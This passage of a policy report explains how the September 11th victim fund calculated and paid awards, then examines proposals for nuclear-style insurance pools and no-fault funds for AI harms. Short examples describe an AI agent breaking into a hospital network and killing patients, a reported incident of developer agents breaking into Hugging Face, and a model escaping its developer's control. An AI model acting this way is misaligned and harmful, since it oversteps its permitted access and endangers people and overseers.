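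In return, claimants gave up the right to sue anyone except a knowing participant in terrorism. They gave it up when they filed, before they knew what they would receive, and could not appeal to a court. In the vaccine programme, claimants see the decision before they choose whether to sue. According to *Final Report of the Special Master* by Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, Feinberg made this decision easier by having his staff meet families to estimate their awards in advance. His staff also treated a claim as filed only once it was substantially complete, so that a family could ask questions without losing its right to sue.

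A lawsuit would have been slow and uncertain. Rabin (2003), in *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund*, thinks passengers' families had a respectable case that the airlines had failed to secure the flight deck. Families of people in the World Trade Center had a weaker case, because they would have had to show that an airline should have foreseen hijackers flying a plane into a building. They could also sue the buildings' owners, but would have had to prove that a better design, at reasonable cost, would have saved lives. A judge let both kinds of claim past the first stage in 2003. The last family still suing over a death settled in 2011, ten years after the attacks.

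### One award, step by step

The fund first estimated the income a victim's family had lost. It usually took the victim's average pay from 1998 to 2001, subtracted tax, and added the value of a pension and health insurance. It then took off 3 per cent for the risk of unemployment and a further share for what the victim would have spent on themselves. It projected the remainder over an average working life, with yearly rises, and converted it to a single sum in 2001 money.

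The fund added fixed amounts to this for suffering, $250,000 for the person who died and $100,000 each for the spouse and every dependant. The $250,000 was roughly what federal programmes paid the families of soldiers and police officers who died on duty. Feinberg used the same amounts for nearly everyone because he saw no defensible way to decide that one victim had suffered more than another. He raised them in 75 cases, such as those of people who survived for weeks with burns.

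Finally, the fund deducted life insurance, survivors' pensions and other benefits triggered by the death. It did not deduct the victim's own retirement savings or gifts from charities. Deducting gifts might have led donors to delay giving until the fund had paid.

The table covers three imaginary victims, all aged 40 with 22 working years left. The tax rates, personal spending and benefits are assumptions, and so is the idea that future pay rises cancel out the discount for receiving the money early.

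| | Office worker, spouse and two children | Trader, spouse and two children | Office worker, single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay | $60,000 | $231,000 | $60,000 |
| After tax | $48,000 | $161,700 | $48,000 |
| With pension and health benefits | $52,800 | $173,340 | $52,800 |
| Less 3% for unemployment | $51,216 | $168,140 | $51,216 |
| Less the victim's own spending | $40,973 | $134,512 | $20,486 |
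| Over 22 years | $901,000 | $2,959,000 | $451,000 |
| Fixed sums for suffering | $550,000 | $550,000 | $250,000 |
| Insurance and other benefits | −$450,000 | −$450,000 | −$200,000 |
| **Award** | **$1,001,000** | **$3,059,000** | **$501,000** |

The trader's family receives three times as much as the married office worker's family, entirely because the trader earned more. The single office worker's relatives receive half as much as the married worker's family, mainly because the fund assumes that a single person would have spent most of their income on themselves.

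Insurance could affect an award as much as the victim's pay did. If the married office worker had bought another $500,000 of life insurance, the fund's deduction for it would have cut the family's award by about half. The family of a similar worker who hadn't bought the extra insurance would not have faced that deduction. Across all claims, these deductions saved the government $2.9 billion, or 29 per cent of the losses the fund had calculated.

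### Why equal deaths drew unequal sums

Congress wanted families to choose the fund over a lawsuit, so it told Feinberg to consider each victim's losses, much as a court would. But it left him to decide how far awards should differ. His standard calculation ignored any income above $231,000, the 98th percentile of American incomes. Families of victims who had earned more could ask for a higher award at a hearing, and many succeeded.

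These are the average awards for deaths, calculated from the totals in the final report:

| Victim's yearly income | Claims paid | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | $0.79 million |
| Under $25,000 | 163 | $1.10 million |
| $25,000 to $99,999 | 1,591 | $1.52 million |
| $100,000 to $199,999 | 633 | $2.30 million |
| $200,000 to $499,999 | 310 | $3.39 million |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | 89 | $4.75 million |
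| $1 million or more | 77 | $5.87 million |

The fund's awards varied much less than victims' incomes. Families of people who earned at least $1 million received about five times as much as families of people who earned under $25,000, although the incomes were at least 40 times as high. Still, victims who had earned $200,000 or more accounted for a sixth of the claims and a third of the money.

The fund also tried to avoid building discrimination into its projections by using men's average working lives, which were longer than women's, for everyone. The average award was still $1.44 million for a woman's death and $2.28 million for a man's, because the calculation started from each victim's actual earnings.

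Some relatives of high earners sued in January 2003, claiming that Feinberg had imposed an illegal cap on awards, and lost in two courts. Firefighters' widows, by contrast, asked why the fund valued a stockbroker's life more highly than that of a man who had died trying to save others. The average award was $1.64 million for a firefighter's death and $2.46 million for the death of someone who worked in finance. Part of the gap arose because the fund deducted the generous pensions paid to firefighters' survivors.

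### What the first fund achieved

Ninety-seven per cent of the families who could have sued over a death claimed from the fund instead. Their awards ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million, with an average of $2.08 million and a median of $1.68 million. Injured survivors received between $500 and $8.6 million. Their median award was $109,000, but a few people with catastrophic injuries received far more than the rest, which raised the average to $393,000.

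Feinberg and colleagues treat the high participation as evidence of success. To encourage claims, staff telephoned families, helped them find documents and resolved doubts in their favour. About half of all claims had a hearing. But the limit on the airlines' liability had also made suing a worse option, so some families may have claimed because they had little choice.

The fund was quicker than the vaccine programme, where a petition takes two to three years. A death claim took an average of 172 days from the arrival of the form to the final award, and about three more months until payment. The Act required a decision within 120 days of filing. This deadline was easier to meet because the fund counted a claim as filed only once it was substantially complete, which for death claims was an average of 97 days after the form arrived.

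The fund was also cheap to run. Administration cost $86.9 million, or 1.2 cents for each dollar awarded, a small fraction of the insurers' rate at Three Mile Island. The rate was low mainly because the awards were so large, though it helped a little that Feinberg and his law firm worked free of charge. The fund spent about $15,600 on administration for each successful claim, which would have been 31 cents per dollar if the average award had been $50,000.

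Injury claims were much harder to predict and decide than death claims. Fund officials had expected to pay about 300 injury claims, according to a Department of Justice audit, but paid 2,680. Another 1,755 injury claims, or 40 per cent of those filed, failed or lapsed, compared with 3 per cent of death claims.

### Illnesses from the dust

Half of the injury awards went to people with asthma or other breathing problems, most of them firefighters. But the fund closed to new claims in December 2003, before many illnesses from the dust had appeared. It also generally required people to have been at the site within 12 hours of the attacks, or 96 hours for rescue workers, which left out many who spent months clearing the debris.

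On 2 January 2011, President Obama signed a law to reopen the fund, as the Federal Register's *James Zadroga 9/11 Health and Compensation Act of 2010* (2011) records. The law is named after a New York police detective who became ill after working at the site and died in 2006. The reopened fund pays people whose health may have suffered from the debris or toxic substances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)* (2019). It covers people who were in the affected areas at any time up to the end of May 2002, including residents, office workers and schoolchildren.

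Unlike the first fund, this one had a budget, which Congress set at $2.775 billion. In December 2015 Congress voted to extend it for another five years, as WSHU's *9/11 Victim Compensation Fund Triples Payments In Past Year* (2016) reports, and raised the total to $7.375 billion.

The fund's money was not enough. By the end of 2018, according to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the fund had awarded $4.75 billion on about 20,900 claims, an average of $227,000. Another 18,700 claims had not yet led to an award. Paying all of them at that average would have cost $4.2 billion, but the fund had $2.6 billion left. Some of those claims would fail, but people were filing about 1,000 new ones a month.

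In February 2019 the special master, Rupa Bhattacharyya, announced that she would cut awards. People with pending claims filed by 1 February would receive half of what the fund calculated, and people who filed later would receive 30 per cent, so the cuts fell hardest on those whose cancers had developed slowly. Someone with losses of $240,000 would get the full amount if the fund had already decided the claim, $120,000 if it was still pending, and $72,000 if the illness had not appeared until that spring.

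After a public campaign by sick responders, Congress removed the budget limit in July 2019 and promised to pay every eligible claim through 2090. The fund then restored the money it had cut from awards. Victims of the dust had waited almost 18 years for the open-ended promise that Congress gave the families of the dead in 2001.

By the end of 2025, people had filed 105,975 claims. The fund had made initial awards on 71,519 of them and awarded $16.88 billion in total, six times its original budget. The average was about $236,000 per successful claim. About 61 per cent of the awards involved cancer.

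Claims are rising again, with 10,461 filed in 2025, 31 per cent more than in 2024. Nearly two-thirds came from people who had lived, worked or studied nearby rather than from responders. The fund estimates that more than 400,000 people were exposed to the dust in New York alone. If another 50,000 of them made successful claims and received the current average award, the government would owe a further $11.8 billion.

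These claims are also harder to prove than the first fund's. Few people kept records that place them in Lower Manhattan on a particular day in 2001. The fund now gets staff lists from employers, unions and police forces to help claimants show they were there. It has still denied about six times as many claims on procedural grounds as on their merits. At the end of 2025 it was deciding claims that people had submitted with full documentation more than 15 months earlier.

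### Is it a model?

Rabin accepts that lawsuits would have served the victims badly. The airlines might have gone bankrupt, the cases would have dragged on, and courts might have compensated passengers' families but not office workers' families. But he doubts that victims of terrorism should have a no-fault fund when victims of other misfortunes do not. After a fire killed 100 people at a Rhode Island nightclub in February 2003, the president of the state's bar association called for consideration of a similar fund. Rabin notes that nobody would propose one for a single family killed by an arsonist, although their loss is just as great.

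He also finds the fund's design inconsistent. A no-fault scheme normally treats compensation as social welfare and focuses on unmet needs. Deducting insurance payouts from awards fits that aim, but replacing a high earner's income does not.

Feinberg has similar doubts. He rejects the argument that the fund was simply what Congress gave families in exchange for protecting the airlines, since Congress could have limited the airlines' liability and left the courts to decide whether that was constitutional. His argument may understate how much the fund helped the airlines. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning about the nuclear liability cap in *Duke Power*, families would have had a stronger case against the airlines' limit if they had received no substitute for their right to sue.

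Feinberg defends the fund as the response of a grieving nation to an event like Pearl Harbor. He does not think the victims' situation justifies it. The families of people who died in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing received nothing comparable, and neither did victims of the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center. National grief explains why Congress acted, but it is a poor basis for deciding whom to compensate, because it depends on how visible and sudden a disaster is. If the same number of people had died one at a time over ten years, their families would probably have received nothing.

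For the same reason, Feinberg advised Congress not to set up a fund in advance for future attacks. (Congress did create a standing federal backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002, but it protects insurers rather than paying victims directly.) Waiting lets Congress fit the payment to the disaster. But it also leaves victims dependent on the political mood at the time, and it gives nobody a reason to prevent the harm, since no company knows what it might have to contribute.

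If Congress created another fund, Feinberg would lean towards paying every family the same amount, which would be faster and cause less resentment. Dividing the first fund's money equally would have given each bereaved family $2.08 million, nearly double the average for victims who earned under $25,000. He expected Congress to choose an amount closer to the $250,000 it pays for a police officer's death. Paying each family $250,000 would have cost only $720 million in total. He thought families should keep their right to sue if payments were at that level.

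Disputes over how much victims should receive have continued. Some families also claim from a separate federal fund for victims of state-sponsored terrorism, and the September 11th fund deducts those payments from its own awards. Edgeworth Economics' *An Empirical Analysis of Payments to Victims of the September 11th Attacks* (2026) concludes that the terrorism fund treats September 11th families inequitably compared with its other claimants. Three women widowed by the attacks commissioned the analysis, so it is better read as evidence of their grievance than as an independent assessment.

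The best argument for using the September 11th fund as a model is its performance. It reached nearly every bereaved family, paid most of them large sums, and finished its work in under three years. Most of the evidence comes from the people who ran it, but the figures on claims, payments and costs are detailed and hard to dispute. They show that a government can compensate thousands of people quickly.

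### What made it possible

Causation was unusually easy to establish for the first fund, because every death traced back to one morning and three places, and nobody seriously disputed the cause. Proposed funds for self-driving car crashes would share some of this advantage, since a collision also has a definite time and place. Causation was much harder to establish for the dust claims, because many concerned cancer and raised the same problem of proof as at Three Mile Island. To avoid arguing over the cause of each tumour, the reopened fund relies largely on a federal health programme that certifies which illnesses count as related to the attacks.

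The fund could also find almost everyone who might claim. Airlines, employers, police and fire departments and state governments supplied lists of the dead, and employers also supplied details of pay and benefits. The hardest disputes were often about who should receive the money, for example when a victim left both a fiancée and parents. Only six awards had to go to a court over such disputes.

Above all, the attacks barely affected the government's ability to pay. The first fund's $7.05 billion was about 0.3 per cent of federal spending in 2004. The airlines contributed nothing to it, and the government could recover money from companies at fault only up to the limits on their liability. Taxpayers could absorb a loss of that size even though no one had set money aside for it. At the same average award, a disaster that killed 100 times as many people would have cost about $600 billion for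 the deaths alone, more than a quarter of federal spending in 2004.

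## Proposals to adapt the nuclear pool to frontier AI

Congress paid for the September 11th fund out of general spending, but it might struggle to do the same after a much larger disaster. Several writers therefore want to arrange funding for AI disasters in advance, using the Price-Anderson nuclear pool as a model. Most of them focus on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

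### The insurance gap in late 2026

In the 1950s American insurers could offer reactor owners $60 million of liability cover, worth more than $500 million in 2019 dollars. Frontier developers would have trouble buying that much today. The reinsurer Munich Re sells cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Specialist AI insurers estimate the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. They have an interest in a high estimate, but even $10 billion would be 200 times Munich Re's limit. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

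Cristian Trout, a researcher who has written about a nuclear-style scheme for AI, asked insurers what catastrophe cover they would offer AI developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reports that a few might provide a few hundred million dollars, at a price of 6 to 10 per cent of the amount insured. The average nuclear reactor site pays about 0.3 per cent for its $500 million of cover. A developer could combine several policies, but Trout expects the market to fail well before total cover reaches $2 billion, and probably not far above $500 million.

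Ordinary business insurance may not fill the gap. Most policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude losses caused by AI, and the broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk falls into this "silent" category. Insurers are starting to exclude such losses. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, published optional clauses that exclude generative AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes two main versions. One excludes claims for both bodily injury and harms such as defamation, while the other leaves bodily injury covered. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have also asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that such exclusions would be a "backward step".

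Insurers worry most that a fault in a widely used model will lead to thousands of claims at once, a risk they cannot price. Kevin Kalinich of Aon says they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives investors a similar warning in the registration statement for its planned sale of shares. National Law Review quotes the company as saying that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list remote risks in these documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so the warning is not a forecast, but it matches what insurers say.

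### Trout's scheme: who would be liable, and for what

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a special liability rule for any "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or what they affected (such as a power grid).

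Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and disables equipment, and two patients die before staff can disconnect it. The two families could claim under Trout's special rule if the agent could easily have reached 500 hospitals, even though two deaths are not a catastrophe on the scale of a meltdown. The Price-Anderson Act is narrower because it removes the need to prove fault only after a substantial release of radiation. The Three Mile Island accident did not meet that requirement, though it might well have qualified under Trout's rule.

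Trout does not settle who would decide which events qualify. That decision could matter a great deal to victims, as it did after Three Mile Island.

Once an event qualified, the developer's liability would be strict, exclusive and limited:

- **Strict.** The developer would pay even if it had taken proper care. It could still argue that the claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the losses afterwards. Trout thinks developers can usually prevent these accidents at the lowest cost, especially as models become more autonomous and users understand less about how they work.
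- **Exclusive.** Victims could claim only from the developer, so they would not have to work out whose mistake was to blame. This would also help insurers. If a developer, a cloud company and a bank each had a $500 million policy, one accident could cost insurers $1.5 billion. With only one party liable, they could put the same money into a single larger policy.
- **Limited.** A cap would apply, set well above what the developer could be expected to pay from its own assets. Trout suggests that a cap much higher than $200 billion would probably not make developers any more careful.

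Developers would have to carry insurance. Trout's first reason, which he shares with Shavell, is that a company that cannot pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent one. His second is that if several developers have to guess how dangerous a new model is, the one with the lowest guess will spend the least on safety and may get ahead. A compulsory premium would make that company pay according to somebody else's estimate of the risk.

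Trout also expects insurers to act as private regulators. They would have no past disasters to calculate premiums from, so they would have to study how a disaster could happen and inspect the companies they cover. Competing insurers often avoid paying for safety research because rivals can use the results and charge less. Trout thinks this would not be a problem with AI catastrophes, because insurers would have to pool their money to offer enough cover.

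These benefits depend on how Congress writes the requirement. In his later article, Trout considers a rule requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm. He predicts that insurers would exclude catastrophes if the rule let them, and that the largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive moves money within a corporate group and has little reason to challenge its owner. Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to insure against a short list of catastrophes that the policy could not exclude, with at least about $2 billion of cover each. He would ban captives and accept only insurers with strong credit ratings. At a premium rate of 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $200 million a year, which Trout believes the major companies could afford.

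### What the government would insure

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a compulsory federal programme for losses too large for any private insurer to cover. To train a model using more than a set amount of computing power, a developer would pay the government a fee for each training run.

The government used to charge reactor owners a similar fee, but it based the amount on the reactor's maximum power, so owners could not reduce it by running the plant more safely. Trout wants his fee to depend on risk. If experts thought a training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a $1 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million. If the developer convinced them it had halved the risk, the fee would fall to $50 million.

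Honest estimates would be hard to get, because the people who know most about a model usually work for the company that would pay the fee. Trout suggests regularly surveying developers and outside experts, using a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and the method rewards answers that prove more common than people predicted. If 30 per cent of the experts put the risk above 1 in 1,000, but the group had predicted that only 15 per cent would, those experts would earn a bonus. In theory, each person does best by answering honestly, as long as enough of the others do too.

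The government could reduce the conflict of interest by ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee. Each developer could still gain by exaggerating the risks that determine its rivals' fees. Trout sees this incentive as protection against collusion, but it could also push the estimates too high. He acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add the most to projects with several backers. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project's budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, bringing the budget to $16 million. It would add nothing if the same $4 million came from one developer. This favours research that helps the whole industry,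 which a single company has little reason to fund.

The two schemes compare as follows:

| | Nuclear pool | Trout's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Event that removes the need to prove fault | Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | Critical AI Occurrence |
| Who is liable | Anyone legally responsible, but the operator's cover pays | The developer alone |
| Cap on liability | About $16.3 billion | Perhaps $200 billion |
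| Compulsory insurance | $500 million per site | At least about $2 billion per developer |
| Losses too large for insurers | Retrospective premiums, then Congress decides | Federal cover, financed by fees |

Trout does not say exactly where private insurance would stop and federal cover would begin. With $2 billion of insurance and a $200 billion cap, the insurance would pay for only 1 per cent of the largest possible claim. Victims would depend on the developer's assets and the government for the rest.

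### An insurer that the developers own

Trout does not expect the insurance market to supply $2 billion policies on its own, so he wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would return any surplus to its members, which would keep premiums down and give members a shared interest in preventing accidents. If developers refused to form one, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

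Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose an AI mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are too slow to do this work, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers instead of an expert investigation of what went wrong. The closest precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual for nuclear companies that requires its members to join INPO, the industry's inspection body. The AI mutual would combine the roles of insurer and inspector.

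At least two of the three have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Rune Kvist, who used to work at Anthropic, co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and Trout was a research fellow there when he published *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). Trout says he completed the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it. Kvist, Trout and Rajiv Dattani had already argued for AI insurance together in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. A rule that made developers buy insurance would probably be good for AIUC's business, though none of this makes the proposal wrong.

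A mutual could bring in expertise that ordinary insurers lack. Developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear companies do for INPO's inspections. But its owners would also be the companies it was supposed to discipline, and if all of them wanted to release models quickly, they could agree on weak standards. Requiring a high credit rating would help, since a rating agency would object to premiums that were too low for the risk. (With so few members, a mutual would also spread losses poorly, a problem that a later section examines.)

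Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another way to create a mutual. If one frontier developer could not pay for a disaster, the others would share the unpaid liability. This would give them a financial reason to watch one another, and they might set up a mutual to protect themselves. The arrangement is closer to the nuclear industry's retrospective premium, because companies would pay for a competitor's accident. It would also raise more money for victims than each developer's insurance alone. But a careful developer might reasonably object to guaranteeing the debts of a reckless one that it had no power to stop.

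### Two other uses of the nuclear model

In *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, Renee Henson applies the nuclear model to a wider range of technologies. She argues that insurers cannot price AI harms in the usual way, and proposes government-backed insurance with its own pricing model and oversight. Her examples include self-driving cars and medical software that estimates patients' risks.

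Henson keeps the nuclear scheme's combination of public support and compensation for victims, but applies it to very different accidents. The nuclear pool exists for a single enormous loss, whereas a faulty medical tool might injure patients one at a time in many hospitals. Frequent accidents also give insurers data, such as how often a self-driving car crashes over a few million journeys. Private insurers may eventually be able to take over, so public insurance for such harms may be useful mainly at the start. Trout would leave routine accidents out of his scheme, partly because customers already press companies to make safe products.

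In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) focus more on safety records than on a pool of money. They want developers to document how they investigate dangers and decide which risks to accept, and suggest that a federal body could certify these practices. They also borrow the principle from nuclear law that an operator is responsible for harm caused by outsiders if it failed to secure its plant. Under that principle, an AI developer with poor security could be liable if someone stole its model and used it to attack a power grid.

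Kierans and colleagues suggest that a liability cap could encourage developers to adopt strict standards voluntarily. Price-Anderson is weak evidence for this because reactor owners have to meet safety standards to get and keep a licence, whether or not they value the cap. A cap might work as a reward for AI developers if Congress gave it only to those with certification, but that would differ from the nuclear arrangement.

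### Would a cap protect companies that could pay?

Critics of the nuclear cap call it a subsidy, and the same objection applies to Trout's cap. He replies that a company's assets already limit how much victims can collect. If a developer could pay $50 billion before going bankrupt, a $200 billion cap would not reduce what victims received, and compulsory insurance would increase it.

This argument has weakened since 2024 because the leading developers have become much more valuable. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams. A disaster would destroy much of that value, and victims would find it hard to turn the rest into cash. But if the company were still worth $500 billion and had caused at least $500 billion in damage, a $200 billion cap could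 shift up to $300 billion of the cost to victims or taxpayers.

Trout also says premiums would be unaffordable without a cap on liability. That would be true if developers had to insure their whole liability, but an insurer that sells $2 billion of cover owes no more than $2 billion, even if the developer's liability is unlimited. A cap therefore protects the developer's shareholders much more than its insurer. Japan made nuclear operators carry a fixed amount of insurance without capping their liability, and Congress could do the same for AI developers.

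*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) offers a different reply to the subsidy objection. The paper recommends three layers like those in the nuclear scheme, with insurers paying first, the AI industry next and the government last. It argues that promising a backstop in advance lets the government demand something in return, and that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net income. The first point is persuasive, because a government would face enormous pressure to help victims anyway and may as well charge for it beforehand. The net income is weak evidence, because no American reactor accident has exhausted even the first layer, so the government's backstop has never had to pay for one.

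### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can judge how risky a particular AI developer is. Cyber insurers have struggled to do this for their own customers, and AI systems change even faster. Trout concedes that the problem is serious, but says a government agency would face it too, because most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. He thinks a mutual would have the best chance of using that expertise.

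The objection is stronger against the claim that insurance would make developers safer than against the case for having money ready. A pool can collect $2 billion from each member even if no one knows which member is most dangerous. But equal premiums would do little to reward care, so safety would depend mostly on inspections, as it does in the nuclear industry.

An exercise used in terrorism insurance could reveal more about AI risks before a disaster happens. Every year, according to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate their losses. A similar exercise for AI could show how many insurers cover companies that depend on the same model, but it would reveal much less about how likely that model is to fail.

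AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes using catastrophe bonds where ordinary insurance cannot cover the risk. Investors buy the bonds and earn interest, but lose some or all of the money they put in if a specified disaster happens. This would bring in money from outside the insurance industry, and investors would demand higher interest from a developer they considered dangerous. They would still need some way to judge the danger, and might refuse to buy.

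### Deployers and missing licences

Exclusive liability could also make the companies that use AI less careful. Suppose a bank connected a model to its payment systems, turned off the developer's safeguards and ignored repeated warnings. If the model then caused a Critical AI Occurrence, victims could not sue the bank. Trout answers that users will have less influence over accidents as models become more autonomous. That may be true of a model that escapes human control, but the argument is less convincing when a business chose what the model could access.

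Congress could reduce the problem by letting the developer recover some of the compensation from a deployer that had acted recklessly. The developer would still pay victims first, so they would not have to search for the right defendant. This would weaken one benefit of exclusive liability, because insurers would again have to set aside money for more than one company. Ordinary liability law would still apply to smaller accidents, so deployers would keep some reason to take care.

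AI also has no equivalent of a reactor licence. The nuclear pool weakens operators' financial incentives to prevent accidents, but the NRC can shut down an unsafe plant. Six companies promised internal controls and outside audits when they signed the White House accord on advanced AI in September 2026. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the agreement is voluntary, with no penalties, supervising agency or government certification. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover executives personally if staff had reported a safety problem under the accord. That might make executives act on reports, or discourage staff from making them.

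Compulsory insurance could act as a kind of private licence, since a developer that no insurer would cover could not legally train its model. Trout says that completely halting AI development for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory" for safety, and he favours guaranteeing that cover is available. But the more firmly the government guarantees cover, the less an insurer's refusal can restrain a dangerous company. Trout says insurance should help regulators learn what safe development involves, not replace them. A scheme that capped developers' liability before any regulator had the power to stop them would give the industry the benefits of the nuclear model without its protections for the public.

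### The dispute over a liability shield

In autumn 2026 American politicians argued about whether AI developers were trying to escape liability. On 15 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government should not give developers a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". A week later Pringle (2026), in *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*, reported Bessent's complaint that developers were warning of possible extinction while asking the government to remove their liability. Bessent also said OpenAI's management was responsible for the July incident in which the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

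The developers' public requests appear to have been narrower than Bessent suggested. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just published an essay calling for slower AI development. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies worked on voluntary standards. Such a waiver would let competitors discuss safety where competition law might otherwise restrict them, but it would not stop an injured person from suing. OpenAI had gone further by backing an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI. Some in the industry had also called for a federal backstop, according to Hindustan Times.

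Of these requests, an exemption would leave victims with nothing unless Congress created a fund. A backstop would give them more money, though some of it would come from taxpayers. A nuclear-style pool would limit the developers' liability but make them insure part of it. Bessent's argument that liability makes companies careful is strongest against an exemption and weaker against a pool if the companies could not have paid for the disaster anyway. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that some people in the AI industry also oppose a shield, because the threat of liability makes developers manage risks properly.

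US senators discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test a developer's products and demand proof that the developer was taking reasonable care, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). They also discussed blocking some state laws on AI risks. President Trump suggested he would not sign new AI rules. In October a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks the same day.

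Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill that would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and accept regular outside reviews. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists no compulsory insurance or compensation fund among the bill's main provisions. But the bill's threshold could serve as a definition of a Critical AI Occurrence, and a court's power to halt a model would partly make up for the lack of a licence.

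Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that a business leaders' group then called for AI liability rules and for letting the government stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The main House bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, originally would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published a new outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

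Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on the continuing argument over state powers. The Treasury and the Democrats who want to make lawsuits easier would both oppose a nuclear-style pool, mainly because of its cap on liability. Compulsory insurance with unlimited liability would avoid that objection, but developers would have much less reason to support it.

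## Proposals to pay for everyday AI injuries without proof of fault

A nuclear-style pool would not help a cyclist knocked down by a self-driving car, or a father who sends £6,000 to a fraudster using an AI copy of his daughter's voice. A company or an insurer could easily pay for losses of this size, but the victim may be unable to prove that anyone was careless, or to find the person responsible. Proposals for paying such people range from a fund for supervised experiments to a national fund for almost any harm involving AI. Britain already has a scheme that pays many victims of deepfake fraud, though it was not designed for AI.

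### A state fund for supervised experiments

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test new products on real customers while a regulator supervises them and relaxes some of the usual rules. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one in 2015, and several governments now run them for AI. The companies usually remain liable for any harm they cause. Utah's programme also specifies that the state owes nothing.

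In *Who Foots the Bill?*, a paper for the 2025 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, Tran argues that regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules, weaken victims' claims. Courts often judge negligence by whether a company broke a safety rule, and a sandbox may have waived that rule. Suppose a small company tests an app that tells patients how urgently they need a doctor, and the regulator has waived a rule that a nurse must check each answer. The app tells a woman with a blood clot to rest at home, and she suffers permanent damage. If she sues for negligence, the company can reply that it followed the regulator's rules.

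Tran proposes a state-backed no-fault fund for people harmed by AI systems tested in sandboxes. Claimants would not have to prove fault or a product defect. Tran thinks the state should pay because it designs the experiment, sets the limits on risk and promotes the technology for the public's benefit. The fund would also let small companies take part without risking bankruptcy over one accident, which Tran considers especially important in poorer countries.

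Tran models the fund on vaccine injury programmes but wants it to be publicly funded, whereas the American programme is funded by a tax on manufacturers. Tran leaves the rest of the design to individual countries, and does not set the amount of compensation, choose who would decide claims or explain how a claimant would prove that an opaque system caused an injury. The fund would operate alongside strict liability, so victims might keep their right to sue, but Tran does not say how the two would fit together.

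It is also unclear how long the cover would last. Tran wants to protect small companies from claims over defects that appear after a product leaves the sandbox. If the state stayed responsible for every product it had tested, an experiment with 500 patients could leave it paying for injuries among five million customers.

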